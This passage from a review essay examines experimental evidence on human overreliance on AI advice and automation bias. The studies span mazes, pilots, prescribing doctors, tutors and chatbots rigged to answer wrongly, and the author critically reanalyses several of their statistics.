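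Vasconcelos and colleagues also conclude that the highlighted path made no difference on easy mazes, but their data are too imprecise to establish this. The 95% interval runs from a roughly ninefold reduction in the odds of overreliance to a roughly fivefold increase, and it includes the reduction they found on hard mazes. People rarely accepted wrong suggestions on easy mazes to begin with, so there was little overreliance for a path to reduce. The first study therefore shows that an explanation can help on hard mazes, but not that it helps less on easy ones.

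Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the opposite pattern. Their explanations, which showed which features of a case had influenced the AI, reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. A path through a maze shows every step, so anyone can check it without knowing the exit, but a list of influential features may reveal an error only to someone who already has a good idea of the right answer, and few people do on a hard decision. In terms of the inequality, the features may be quick to read, but they help people catch a smaller share of errors as the task gets harder.

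An explanation can also make checking faster but less reliable. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers about a document were correct. They worked more efficiently when given either passages from the document or AI-written explanations than with the document alone, and their overall accuracy did not fall. But with the explanations, they relied on the answers more and missed errors. On complex answers, such as lists and summaries, they were somewhat less accurate with either aid than with the document alone. People who choose a way of checking only because it takes little effort may therefore miss errors.

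### Whether people chose to rely on the AI

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is "in part, a strategic choice", but there is another possible explanation for the results of their first study. People may have tried hard to solve the large mazes, failed to notice that the AI was wrong, and accepted its answer because they had no better one. In that case, they would have overrelied more on these harder mazes without choosing to save effort. Records of how long people spent on each maze would help to separate the two explanations.

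The bonus study is better evidence that reliance is a choice, because a larger payment doesn't make a maze easier or an error more visible. Each person solved hard mazes for both bonuses, so differences in ability between people can't explain the result. Participants must have been able to avoid some of the errors they accepted when the bonus was a cent.

Accepting those errors was reasonable if the workers cared only about money. The AI was right on 12 of the 16 mazes in this study, so perfect checking would raise the success rate from 75% to 100%. That is worth at most 0.25 cents per maze with the small bonus and 12.5 cents with the large one. At the workers' rate of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts pay for 0.75 and 37.5 seconds of work. In the first three studies, a right answer earned no bonus, so anyone who checked must have cared about being right for some other reason. Studies with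 flat pay may exaggerate how much people overrely when mistakes have consequences for them.

The last study directly measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They could do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with a suggestion and an explanation for 50. If they chose the explanation, the next offer for it dropped to 25 credits, and if they refused, it rose to 75. After five choices, the difference between 100 and the latest offer was the amount they would give up. People gave up 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29), and 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions (10 to 28).

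The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents on a medium maze. Both options included the AI's suggestion, although Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes the choice as working alone or getting the AI's help, as the original paper sometimes does. The study therefore shows that people valued help with checking more on harder mazes, which fits the account, but it doesn't show what they would pay for the AI's answer.

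Before the mazes, the researchers had tried a more realistic task. They registered two studies in which people answered questions about either one or five paragraphs of a Wikipedia article, but stopped early because the effects looked small. They think five paragraphs were too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed for keywords. That is plausible, but the support for the account still comes from a task they picked because it let them control effort precisely. The account also risks circularity, because nobody can see effort directly, and a failed prediction can always be explained by supposing that the task took more or less effort than expected. The pay test reduces this risk by measuring the value of an explanation separately from overreliance.

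Even if the account is right, people may not have known what they were doing. In *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, an earlier version of the first study, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) call overreliance the result of "an unconscious strategic choice". The later paper also describes people as weighing costs and benefits "subconsciously". This is "choice" in the economist's sense, meaning that behaviour changes with costs and rewards. Someone can put less effort into a dull maze without deciding to let the AI answer for them.

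### Paying people to work alone

Holstein and colleagues showed 180 people distorted photographs, each with an AI's label and confidence level, and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30. For each photograph, people pressed a button either to follow the AI or to solve the task themselves, in which case the AI's label disappeared. This is close to knowing adoption, because people had to decide whether to take the AI's answer before they could move on.

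One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer, however they got it. A second group earned 3 pence plus a bonus of 3 pence if they had solved the photograph themselves. A third group earned 3 pence plus a bonus of 6 pence for solving it themselves, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

| Payment | Followed the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
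| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses strongly affected which button people pressed, so this kind of reliance clearly responds to payoffs. The drop in reliance is large enough to pass any reasonable significance test. The bonuses had almost no effect on accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as statistically significant, with *t* values of 5 to 6, but the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, that would normally give a *t* of about 0.5, which is well within chance.

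Some people also pressed "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Answers that matched the AI's after pressing "solve" were much more common with a bonus on every photograph (45%) than without one (17%). Some of these matches must be honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they had copied the AI's answer for the money. If researchers had counted only button presses, they would have thought these people had stopped relying on the AI.

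Without a bonus, people already chose fairly well. They followed the AI on 73% of the photographs where it did better than people and on 22% of those where people did better. Bonuses reduced both figures, so people also followed the AI less on the photographs where it did better. The displayed confidence probably helped them choose, and most chatbots don't show anything comparable.

### What people bid for an AI that makes mistakes

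To decide whether to accept an AI's answer, people need some idea of how likely it is to be right. That is difficult because AI ability is uneven across tasks, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". An AI can fail at something people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, and succeed at something they find hard, such as working in dozens of languages. A person's own sense of difficulty can therefore be a poor guide to where the AI will fail.

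In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded.

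After people bid for the tool, a computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. The bid determined whether they got the tool but not what they paid for it, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance to use the tool was worth to them. Someone who expected the tool to succeed 60% of the time, and who didn't mind risk or the effort of writing a prompt, should have bid $0.30.

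| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Success rate that the bid implies | Success rate in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | 70% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | 50% |

People bid 6 cents less for a tool that failed five times in the demonstration than for one that failed once, although the expected reward was 20 cents lower if the demonstration was a fair guide. They seemed to bid far too little for a tool with a 90% success rate and slightly too little for one that failed half the time. Their caution may have been sensible, because they had to write the descriptions themselves and might have doubted their ability. On average, the bids showed no sign of overtrust.

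Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, citing earlier research in which people judged a model less accurate when it got something easy wrong. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was probably smaller than the 5 cents the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

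This could mean that people don't mind uneven ability, but the experiment also made the unevenness easy to learn. The demonstration ran from simple to complex diagrams or the reverse, so all the failures came near the beginning or the end. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could still bid confidently for a complex one. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. This result came from an exploratory comparison, but it remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

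The bidders could not earn the reward by drawing the diagram themselves, so a low bid meant that they expected the tool to fail or disliked the gamble, not that they preferred to work alone. In terms of the inequality, the experiment is about *q* and leaves out *p* and *c*. When the researchers asked how difficult a diagram seemed, the answers were also about the tool, such as how many attempts it would need. The experiment can't show whether people want an AI more when they need more help. Letting people choose between the tool and a drawing program for the same reward would test that.

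### A simulation in which difficulty raises overreliance

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* applies the cost-benefit account to a simulated population. At each of 100 steps, each of 400 agents chooses whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. Agents usually pick the option that looks most valuable, with some randomness, and then revise their beliefs about how good the AI is. Overreliance rose from about 0.02 on easy tasks to 0.38 on the hardest when the AI was poor, but reached only 0.16 on the hardest when the AI was good.

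Several of the simulation's assumptions push the result in this direction by making it relatively more attractive to accept suggestions on hard tasks. Solving a task and checking an answer both take more effort as difficulty increases, while the effort of accepting a suggestion stays the same. Agents also get worse at noticing wrong answers as tasks get harder.

The AI's accuracy also drops with difficulty, which raises the overreliance score even if nobody changes their behaviour. An unchecked answer counts as 1 if it is wrong and 0.5 if it is partly correct. If agents always accepted 60% of answers without checking, and the share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 50%, the score would rise from 0.06 to 0.30. Like other outcome-based measures, the score also counts good choices that turn out badly as overreliance, so even an ideal agent scores 0.15 in one example.

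The simulation shows only what the cost-benefit account predicts under these assumptions. Biswas, who built it, describes it as a theoretical tool and didn't fit it to data on human behaviour. Different rules could give a different result. For example, overreliance might not rise at all if checking took less effort relative to solving as tasks got harder, as it did with a highlighted path through a maze.

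The simulation may be more useful for suggesting new experiments. In some runs, agents could see their neighbours accepting answers unchecked, which made them more likely to do the same. In those runs, cutting the effort of checking by three quarters raised the share of checked answers only from 4% to 12%. The maze studies tested people one at a time, so they can't show whether a quick way to check would still help in an office where nobody else checks.

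### A choice can still be a mistake

The main objection to the cost-benefit account is that people may misjudge the costs and benefits. They can overestimate the AI, underestimate themselves or mistake a glance at an explanation for a proper check. Someone who accepts an answer for these reasons has responded to costs and benefits as they see them, but has still made a mistake. The maze studies can't show how common this is, because the researchers designed them to exclude differences in trust.

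Surveys show that people see checking an AI's output as a choice, but they don't show that people choose well. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a chatbot's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Many of those who verify selectively said their decision depended on what was at stake, as the effort-and-payoff account predicts. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, 86% of participants said they could check an AI's answers to simple problems, and 59% said they could for complex ones. Participants therefore recognised that checking gets harder as problems become more complex, but the study did not test whether those who felt able to check actually were.

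A defender of the account can reply that it describes how people respond to their beliefs, which often need to be only roughly right. In the invented example, with a $1 prize, accepting the AI's answer to the hard task is better than working alone if the AI is right more than 45% of the time. Someone who thinks it is right 80% of the time when it is actually right 50% of the time is badly mistaken, but still makes the better of those two choices. With a $5 prize, the AI would have to be right more than 77% of the time, so the same belief could lead to a costly mistake. Overtrust therefore does the most harm when the stakes are high and people have no good way to check the answer.

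This reply answers the objection that people are simply irrational. It doesn't show that their reliance is sensible, because that also depends on who bears the consequences of the errors. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If doing the task takes the worker 4 units of effort and a right answer is worth 14 units to them, they gain by accepting the AI's answer whenever its accuracy is above 46%. The employer bears only part of the burden of that effort and values a right answer at 26 units, so they would want the AI to be right at least 70% of the time. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's errors will then accept its answers, even knowing exactly how accurate it is, and the employer will be worse off than with no AI.

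## Automation bias in monitoring and professional work

Concern about people accepting a machine's output unchecked began in aviation. By the 1990s, computers did much of the routine work of flying, and pilots spent more of their time watching screens. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots for two kinds of error in a flight simulator whose automation sometimes failed.

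An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A doctor who relies on prescribing software to warn of dangerous drug combinations may prescribe one that isn't in the software's database. A commission error happens when someone follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a display shows a fire warning, although all the other instruments look normal.

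In a flight simulator, pilots missed about 55% of the automation's failures, and everyone who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine. Yet in interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle after such a message, not shut it down. Even experts can be badly wrong about how they use automation, including in safety-critical work.

### Students who stopped watching the gauges

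People also miss things without automation, so the pilots' omissions could have been ordinary lapses. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested this. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map.

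Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
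| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | |
| Right responses, of the other 88 events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Right responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(In the first row, any response counted as noticing the event, even pressing the wrong button, so the 3% isn't comparable with the 18% of ordinary events that students without the aid got wrong.)

The aid was useful overall, but when it failed to announce an event, students who had it were far more likely to miss the event than students who didn't. Students without the aid almost always noticed these events, so ordinary lapses don't explain the omissions.

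Each judgement was easy, such as whether a pointer was in a red zone. Yet students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, even though a glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate would have shown the mistake. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. People can therefore rely far too much on a machine even when the task is easy, provided they also have something else to do.

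The students didn't overrate the aid either. It announced 94% of events and gave the right instruction equally often, but they estimated both figures at about 82%. As a group, they overrelied on the aid without overtrusting it. Trust still mattered somewhat, because students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). In Skitka's summary, by contrast, the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, which contradicts the signs of the published correlations.

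Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map followed more wrong instructions (0.66, the strongest correlation) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). Students who found the task easy also followed more wrong instructions. This is the opposite of what one would expect if difficulty drives reliance, but they rated the difficulty afterwards, and the task may have felt easy because they weren't checking anything.

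### Attention, and why a busy task is not the same as a hard one

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments like these and explained the errors in terms of attention. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything, so if a machine usually handles one task well, it makes sense to attend to the others. Each time nothing goes wrong, checking seems less necessary, which researchers call "learned carelessness". When the machine fails, the person may not look at the evidence, may look at it without taking it in, or may notice the contradiction and dismiss it.

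On this account, workload matters because other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, while someone with nothing else to do can watch the gauges. It also explains why experts make these errors and why practice alone doesn't eliminate them, since skill at reading an instrument doesn't help someone who isn't looking at it. People monitor a machine better when its reliability varies over time, presumably because they can't get used to assuming that it works.

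Workload is how much competes for a person's attention. It differs from the difficulty of a judgement, which is how likely the person is to get it wrong even with full attention. The students had a high workload but easy judgements, whereas a dermatologist studying an unusual lesion in a quiet room has a low workload but a difficult judgement. Someone thinking of unusual uses for a tyre is in a similar position to the dermatologist. Evidence that busy people miss problems that an alarm fails to flag therefore does little to show whether people take more ideas from an AI when a prompt is hard.

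Complex tasks and interruptions do not always increase automation bias errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which medical students prescribed drugs with the help of software alerts. The researchers varied how complex the cases were and whether they interrupted the students. The students made both omission and commission errors, but neither complexity nor interruptions affected how many they made.

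A further analysis of whether mental load had caused the omissions found that students who made them had experienced less load than those who made none. As with the students in the flight simulator, this is probably because not checking takes less effort. If so, load measured during or after the task partly depends on how people used the machine, and a low score doesn't show that the task was undemanding.

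*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) varied the difficulty of single judgements and did find an effect. People classified shapes with help from an automated cue, which influenced them more when the shapes were hard to classify. Wrong cues could make them do worse. In the first experiment, people worked with one level of reliability at a time, and the cue also made them more efficient on hard shapes. This benefit was less clear in the second experiment, where reliable, unreliable and absent cues came in random order. People may have needed a run of trials with the same aid to learn how much to rely on it. If so, the result would reflect sensible use of advice as much as bias.

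### Telling people to check

If the problem is that people don't check, an obvious remedy is to tell them to. Skitka's second experiment tried this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. One group was told it *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and another that it *must*. A third group was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

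| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Neither the on-screen reminder nor having a partner made a difference. Nothing the researchers tried reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

Explaining the errors seems to have helped crews handle wrong instructions, but the evidence is weaker than Skitka reports. The reported F = 12.80 doesn't fit the published averages and standard deviations, which give an F of about 3.8 (p ≈ 0.03) with 32 crews in each group. After this correction, the difference between 3.84 and 2.59 is still statistically significant, but the difference between 3.31 and 2.59 is not, so the experiment can't show that explaining the errors works better than ordering people to check.

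In the study of pairs, the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work through while they helped to monitor the flight. A second person with no other task might have caught more.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The prescribing researchers also wrote that attempts to get people to verify had produced "little success". Even the best-trained group of students in Skitka's experiment followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

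### What the study of prescribing doctors found about difficulty

A 2014 study by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt has become a standard reference for the claim that people rely on machines more when a task is difficult. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives a fuller account. Twenty-six British general practitioners each prescribed for 20 written cases, ten of medium difficulty and ten hard. For each case, they chose a treatment, saw advice from a simulated computer system, and could then change their choice. The advice was right 70% of the time at both difficulty levels.

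The doctors were less accurate and less confident on the hard cases before they saw any advice, so the cases did differ in difficulty. They also changed more of their prescriptions on the hard cases, but not significantly more. Goddard gives p = 0.06, which corresponds to a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives about 0.12. Goddard defines automation bias as replacing a right prescription with a wrong one, and the difference in how often doctors did this was not close to significant.

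Other researchers stated the claim more firmly when they repeated it. Goddard lists difficulty in the thesis's abstract among the factors that "influenced rate of decision switching". Bouaud and Koutkias (2015), in *Computerized Clinical Decision Support*, summarise the 2014 article and name difficulty as one of the main influences on whether doctors changed their decisions. In 2024, Kücking and colleagues introduced a study of AI in diagnosis by saying that earlier research highlights difficulty as a key determinant of automation bias. Ashkinaze and colleagues also cited work by Goddard and colleagues to argue that their brainstorming result was more than chance.

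With only 26 doctors, the study could easily have missed a real effect. But even a significant increase in changed prescriptions would have been hard to interpret, because doctors can disagree with the advice more often on hard cases. Suppose they get 60% of medium cases and 40% of hard cases right on their own, and the computer's advice is 70% accurate. They will then disagree with it in 46% of medium cases and 54% of hard ones, leaving aside cases where both are wrong. If they switch to the computer's advice in the same share of disagreements, they will still change more prescriptions on hard cases. To show that difficulty makes people more willing to defer, researchers have to count changes as a share of disagreements.

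The study has firmer results on confidence. On a six-point scale, doctors' confidence in their first choice averaged 3.76 when they later changed it and 4.5 when they kept it. They were also less confident on hard cases. Together, these results fit the crowd-counting experiments, where difficulty increased reliance partly by making people doubt themselves.

Doctors who trusted computer advice in general changed no more prescriptions than those who didn't, but doctors who trusted this particular system changed more. However, they rated their trust in the system at the end, and may have felt obliged to say they trusted it after taking its advice several times. Four doctors called the system unreliable, yet each had changed between two and four prescriptions, and two of them had replaced a right prescription with a wrong one.

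### How often the doctors followed wrong advice

Goddard reports that the doctors followed 17.3% of the wrong advice, which is the 27 times they gave up a right prescription divided by the 156 times they received wrong advice. This understates the problem because the 156 cases include some where the doctor's first choice was already wrong, so there was no right answer to give up. The doctors' first choices were right in 262 of the 520 cases, and the computer gave wrong advice at random in 30% of cases, so the doctors should have received wrong advice after a right first choice about 79 times. They gave up the right answer in roughly 34% of those cases.

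By the same reasoning, the doctors received correct advice on an estimated 181 of their 258 initial wrong choices. They corrected 68 of those 181, or 38%. They were barely more willing to accept correct advice than incorrect advice, and they benefited from the system mainly because most of its advice was correct.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 50% to 58%, while accepting all the advice would have given 70%. If they couldn't tell good advice from bad, they should have deferred more often, even though deferring caused their 27 new errors. With real patients, the severity of each error would also matter, but in these figures a less suitable antibiotic and a dangerous overdose each count as one wrong prescription.

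The doctors were also an unusual group. A mailing company sent the invitation to about 3,000 general practitioners, and the researchers approached others through contacts, but only 34 registered and 26 finished. Because so few took part, the researchers dropped a planned comparison of doctors working with and without time pressure, which would have separated the effects of pressure and difficulty.

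### A test with 9,000 members of the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, avoided the problem of small samples by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. Participants had no joystick to handle and no other instruments to watch, so the experiment tested judgement rather than divided attention.

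The main finding was that people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

They also report that people's decisions were affected by how difficult the identification was and whether the adviser sounded highly competent. This is better evidence that difficulty matters than the prescribing study provides, if only because the study was larger. As with the doctors, however, people who change their answer on a hard picture may have more reason to change it. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, and the pilots' response to the false engine fire shows how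 differently people can behave when they are flying the aircraft.

### Doctors with a partly wrong chatbot

Newer experiments use language models and other modern AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. One group saw suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

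The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the second group's cases contained mistakes, so if the other half were unaffected, the loss on the cases with mistakes was about 28 points. The course on AI didn't prevent this loss, but the trial can't show whether it reduced it, because every participant had taken the course. Nobody worked without ChatGPT, so the trial also doesn't show whether a partly wrong chatbot is worse than none.

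Clinicians also miss a machine's errors outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they didn't need.

The rates of following wrong advice vary widely:

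| People | What counts as following wrong advice | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Skitka's first experiment | Acting on a wrong instruction | 65% |
| Students in Skitka's second experiment | Acting on a wrong instruction | 54% |
| General practitioners | Giving up a right first choice | about 34% |
| Dermatologists | Giving up a right first answer | 14% |
| Tutors judging praise | Giving the same wrong answer as the AI | 66% (52% without AI) |
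| Lay people judging praise | Giving the same wrong answer as the AI | 76% (54% without AI) |

The doctors and dermatologists, who had the lowest rates, had to give their own answers before seeing the machine's. The others saw the machine's output straight away. Answering first may protect people because it makes them look at the evidence and gives them an answer to defend. But the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

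The figure for dermatologists comes from the study by Küper and colleagues, in which the doctors gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones (10%). Answers near the middle of the scale were scored strictly, which made it easier to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. On average, the doctors moved slightly further towards good advice than towards bad, so the result doesn't mean they preferred bad advice.

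### Does expertise help?

Experienced professionals tend to take less of a machine's advice. Among the general practitioners, those with more years of practice changed fewer prescriptions, a fairly strong correlation (−0.61), but they were not significantly more accurate before or after the advice. Since the advice was right more often than they were, changing fewer prescriptions probably didn't help their patients. Küper and colleagues found a similar but very small effect in dermatologists, whose trust in the AI declined with experience, and their reliance with it.

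Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants read what tutors had said to students who solved a maths problem and judged whether it was effective praise, meaning praise for specific effort instead of a vague "good job". In some rounds they saw GPT-4's verdict, which was right for 16 of every 20 responses. The published percentages give these average numbers of mistakes:

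| Mistakes per 20 responses | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI verdict | Lay people, no AI | Lay people, AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the 16 that the AI got right | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| On the 4 that the AI got wrong | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Total | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The lay people followed the AI more than the tutors did, which hurt them more when it was wrong and helped them more when it was right. Participants in either group would have made only four mistakes if they had copied all the AI's verdicts. Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise led tutors to override good advice. However, without AI the tutors did no better than the lay people, so they had no expertise at this task to rely on. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. The benefit from AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

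The last four responses in each set, which GPT-4 misjudged, also tended to be hard for people. Without any AI, people got more than half of them wrong, compared with about a quarter of the others. Someone who consulted GPT-4 only on the hard responses would therefore have used it where it was least reliable. Because people made so many of these errors without AI, the 66% and 76% greatly overstate its influence. Its wrong verdicts raised the error rate on these responses by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 points for lay people.

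Adding a written explanation raised the tutors' error rate on these responses to 75% and the lay people's to 80%. People spent 10 to 12 seconds on each response with the explanation, compared with six or seven without it. They evidently read the AI's reasons but did not check them effectively.

Studies of other professions give mixed results on the effect of experience. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and the inexperienced ones were more likely to follow the AI. Mosier and others, however, have found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. The difference makes sense if expertise mainly helps people who have looked at the evidence. A radiologist has to examine the mammogram and can compare her own reading with the AI's, whereas a pilot who has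 seen the automation work for thousands of hours may not look at the instrument.

### Knowing the source without checking the answer

The people in these experiments knew the advice or instructions came from a machine. The students' aid had its own corner of the screen, and the researchers told them it could be wrong. In the brainstorming experiment, it was unclear whether volunteers noticed the labels or guessed the source without them. Monitoring experiments largely avoid that uncertainty, but they show that knowing the source can do little to protect people.

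Knowing adoption and automation bias overlap when someone sees a machine's suggestion and wrongly decides to take it. Some of the general practitioners said they followed the advice when they were unsure what to prescribe or when it looked better than their own choice. They knew where the advice came from and chose to follow it, so if it was wrong, their error was both a knowing adoption and a commission error.

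In an omission error, there is no suggestion to adopt. A student who misses a gauge in the red zone has treated the lack of an announcement as a sign that all is well, probably without realising it. Many commission errors also aren't made "knowingly" in the ordinary sense. The pilots who shut down an engine knew that a computer had reported the fire, but they may not have realised that they were acting on that report alone. If they had, they would have been knowingly breaking a rule they claimed to follow.

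People can know that an answer came from a machine without realising that they haven't checked it. Skitka's findings on responsibility suggest that some students were at least partly aware that they weren't checking, since those who felt the aid had taken over the monitoring made the most errors. Leaving the gauges to the aid could have been a reasonable way to save effort, as the cost-benefit account suggests. But the students answered these questions at the end, so their answers may have been after-the-fact explanations of their behaviour. To find out how often people know that they have skipped a check, researchers could ask them straight after a decision whether they had looked at the gauge, and compare their answers with a recording of their eye movements.

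Creative work has no equivalent of the gauge, so someone who adopts a labelled AI idea for using a tyre hasn't ignored an instrument that would have shown the idea to be wrong. Research on automation bias therefore gives only limited support to the claim that people knowingly adopt AI ideas on hard prompts. The best-established errors in that research occur when people are busy with something else and fail to make an easy judgement, and the prescribing study often cited on difficulty found no significant effect.

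## Experiments with chatbots that give wrong answers

The pilots and students who followed false warnings were busy with other tasks, and the machine's messages appeared whether they wanted them or not. Someone who asks a chatbot for help has to stop, type a question and read the reply, so they almost certainly know where the answer came from. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three preregistered experiments in which people could consult a chatbot about short reasoning puzzles. The researchers had secretly made it give wrong answers about half the time. Across 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts, those who consulted the chatbot usually accepted its answer, whether it was right or wrong, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender".

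### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles were reworded versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known original, someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10. The bat is $1 dearer than the ball, and the task is to find the ball's price. Most people first think of 10 cents because, as *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* explains, $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Anyone can check an answer in seconds by adding the two prices.

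In the first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles in a laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had a ChatGPT window on the screen that they could use as they liked. If they asked about the current puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. It responded normally to anything else.

People consulted the chatbot on about 54% of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Both of these last figures include puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot.

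As with the tutors and lay people who judged praise, the 79.8% overstates the AI's influence. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the usual mistake on such puzzles is the tempting answer, the same one the faulty chatbot gave. Shaw and Nave didn't record first answers, so nobody can calculate how often people gave up a right answer. If the people who consulted the chatbot were about as good at the puzzles as everyone else, its wrong answers raised their error rate from 54% to at least 79.8%.

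### Where the figures of 73% and 80% come from

On puzzles where people consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all three. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes the 80% figure from an interview with Shaw. The pooled figure is lower mainly because it includes people who earned a bonus for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They followed only about 58% of the wrong answers.

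In the first experiment, people consulted the faulty chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was available. They followed its wrong answer on 79.8% of those, or 42% of all the puzzles where it was available.

### A time limit, and pay with feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people solved puzzles with either a 30-second limit per puzzle or no limit. In the third, 450 people either received nothing extra for right answers or earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each one, with immediate feedback. In both experiments, everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle, which provided the comparison without AI.

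| Experiment and condition | Right without the chatbot | Right with the chatbot available | Wrong answers followed after consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | 45.8% | 51.3% | 79.8% |
| 2. No time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 74.6% |
| 2. 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% | 72.3% |
| 3. No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| 3. Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 57.7% |

(The 51.3% is the average of 71.0% and 31.5%.)

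Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people did slightly better than without it in four of the five conditions, because a chatbot that is right half the time is slightly more accurate than a person who is right 46% of the time. The exception was the group with a bonus and feedback, who solved 64% of the puzzles unaided and so had little to gain from the chatbot. They also followed its wrong answers least. People therefore relied on the chatbot less when it had less to offer them, which was sensible, but in every condition they could have done far better by checking its answers.

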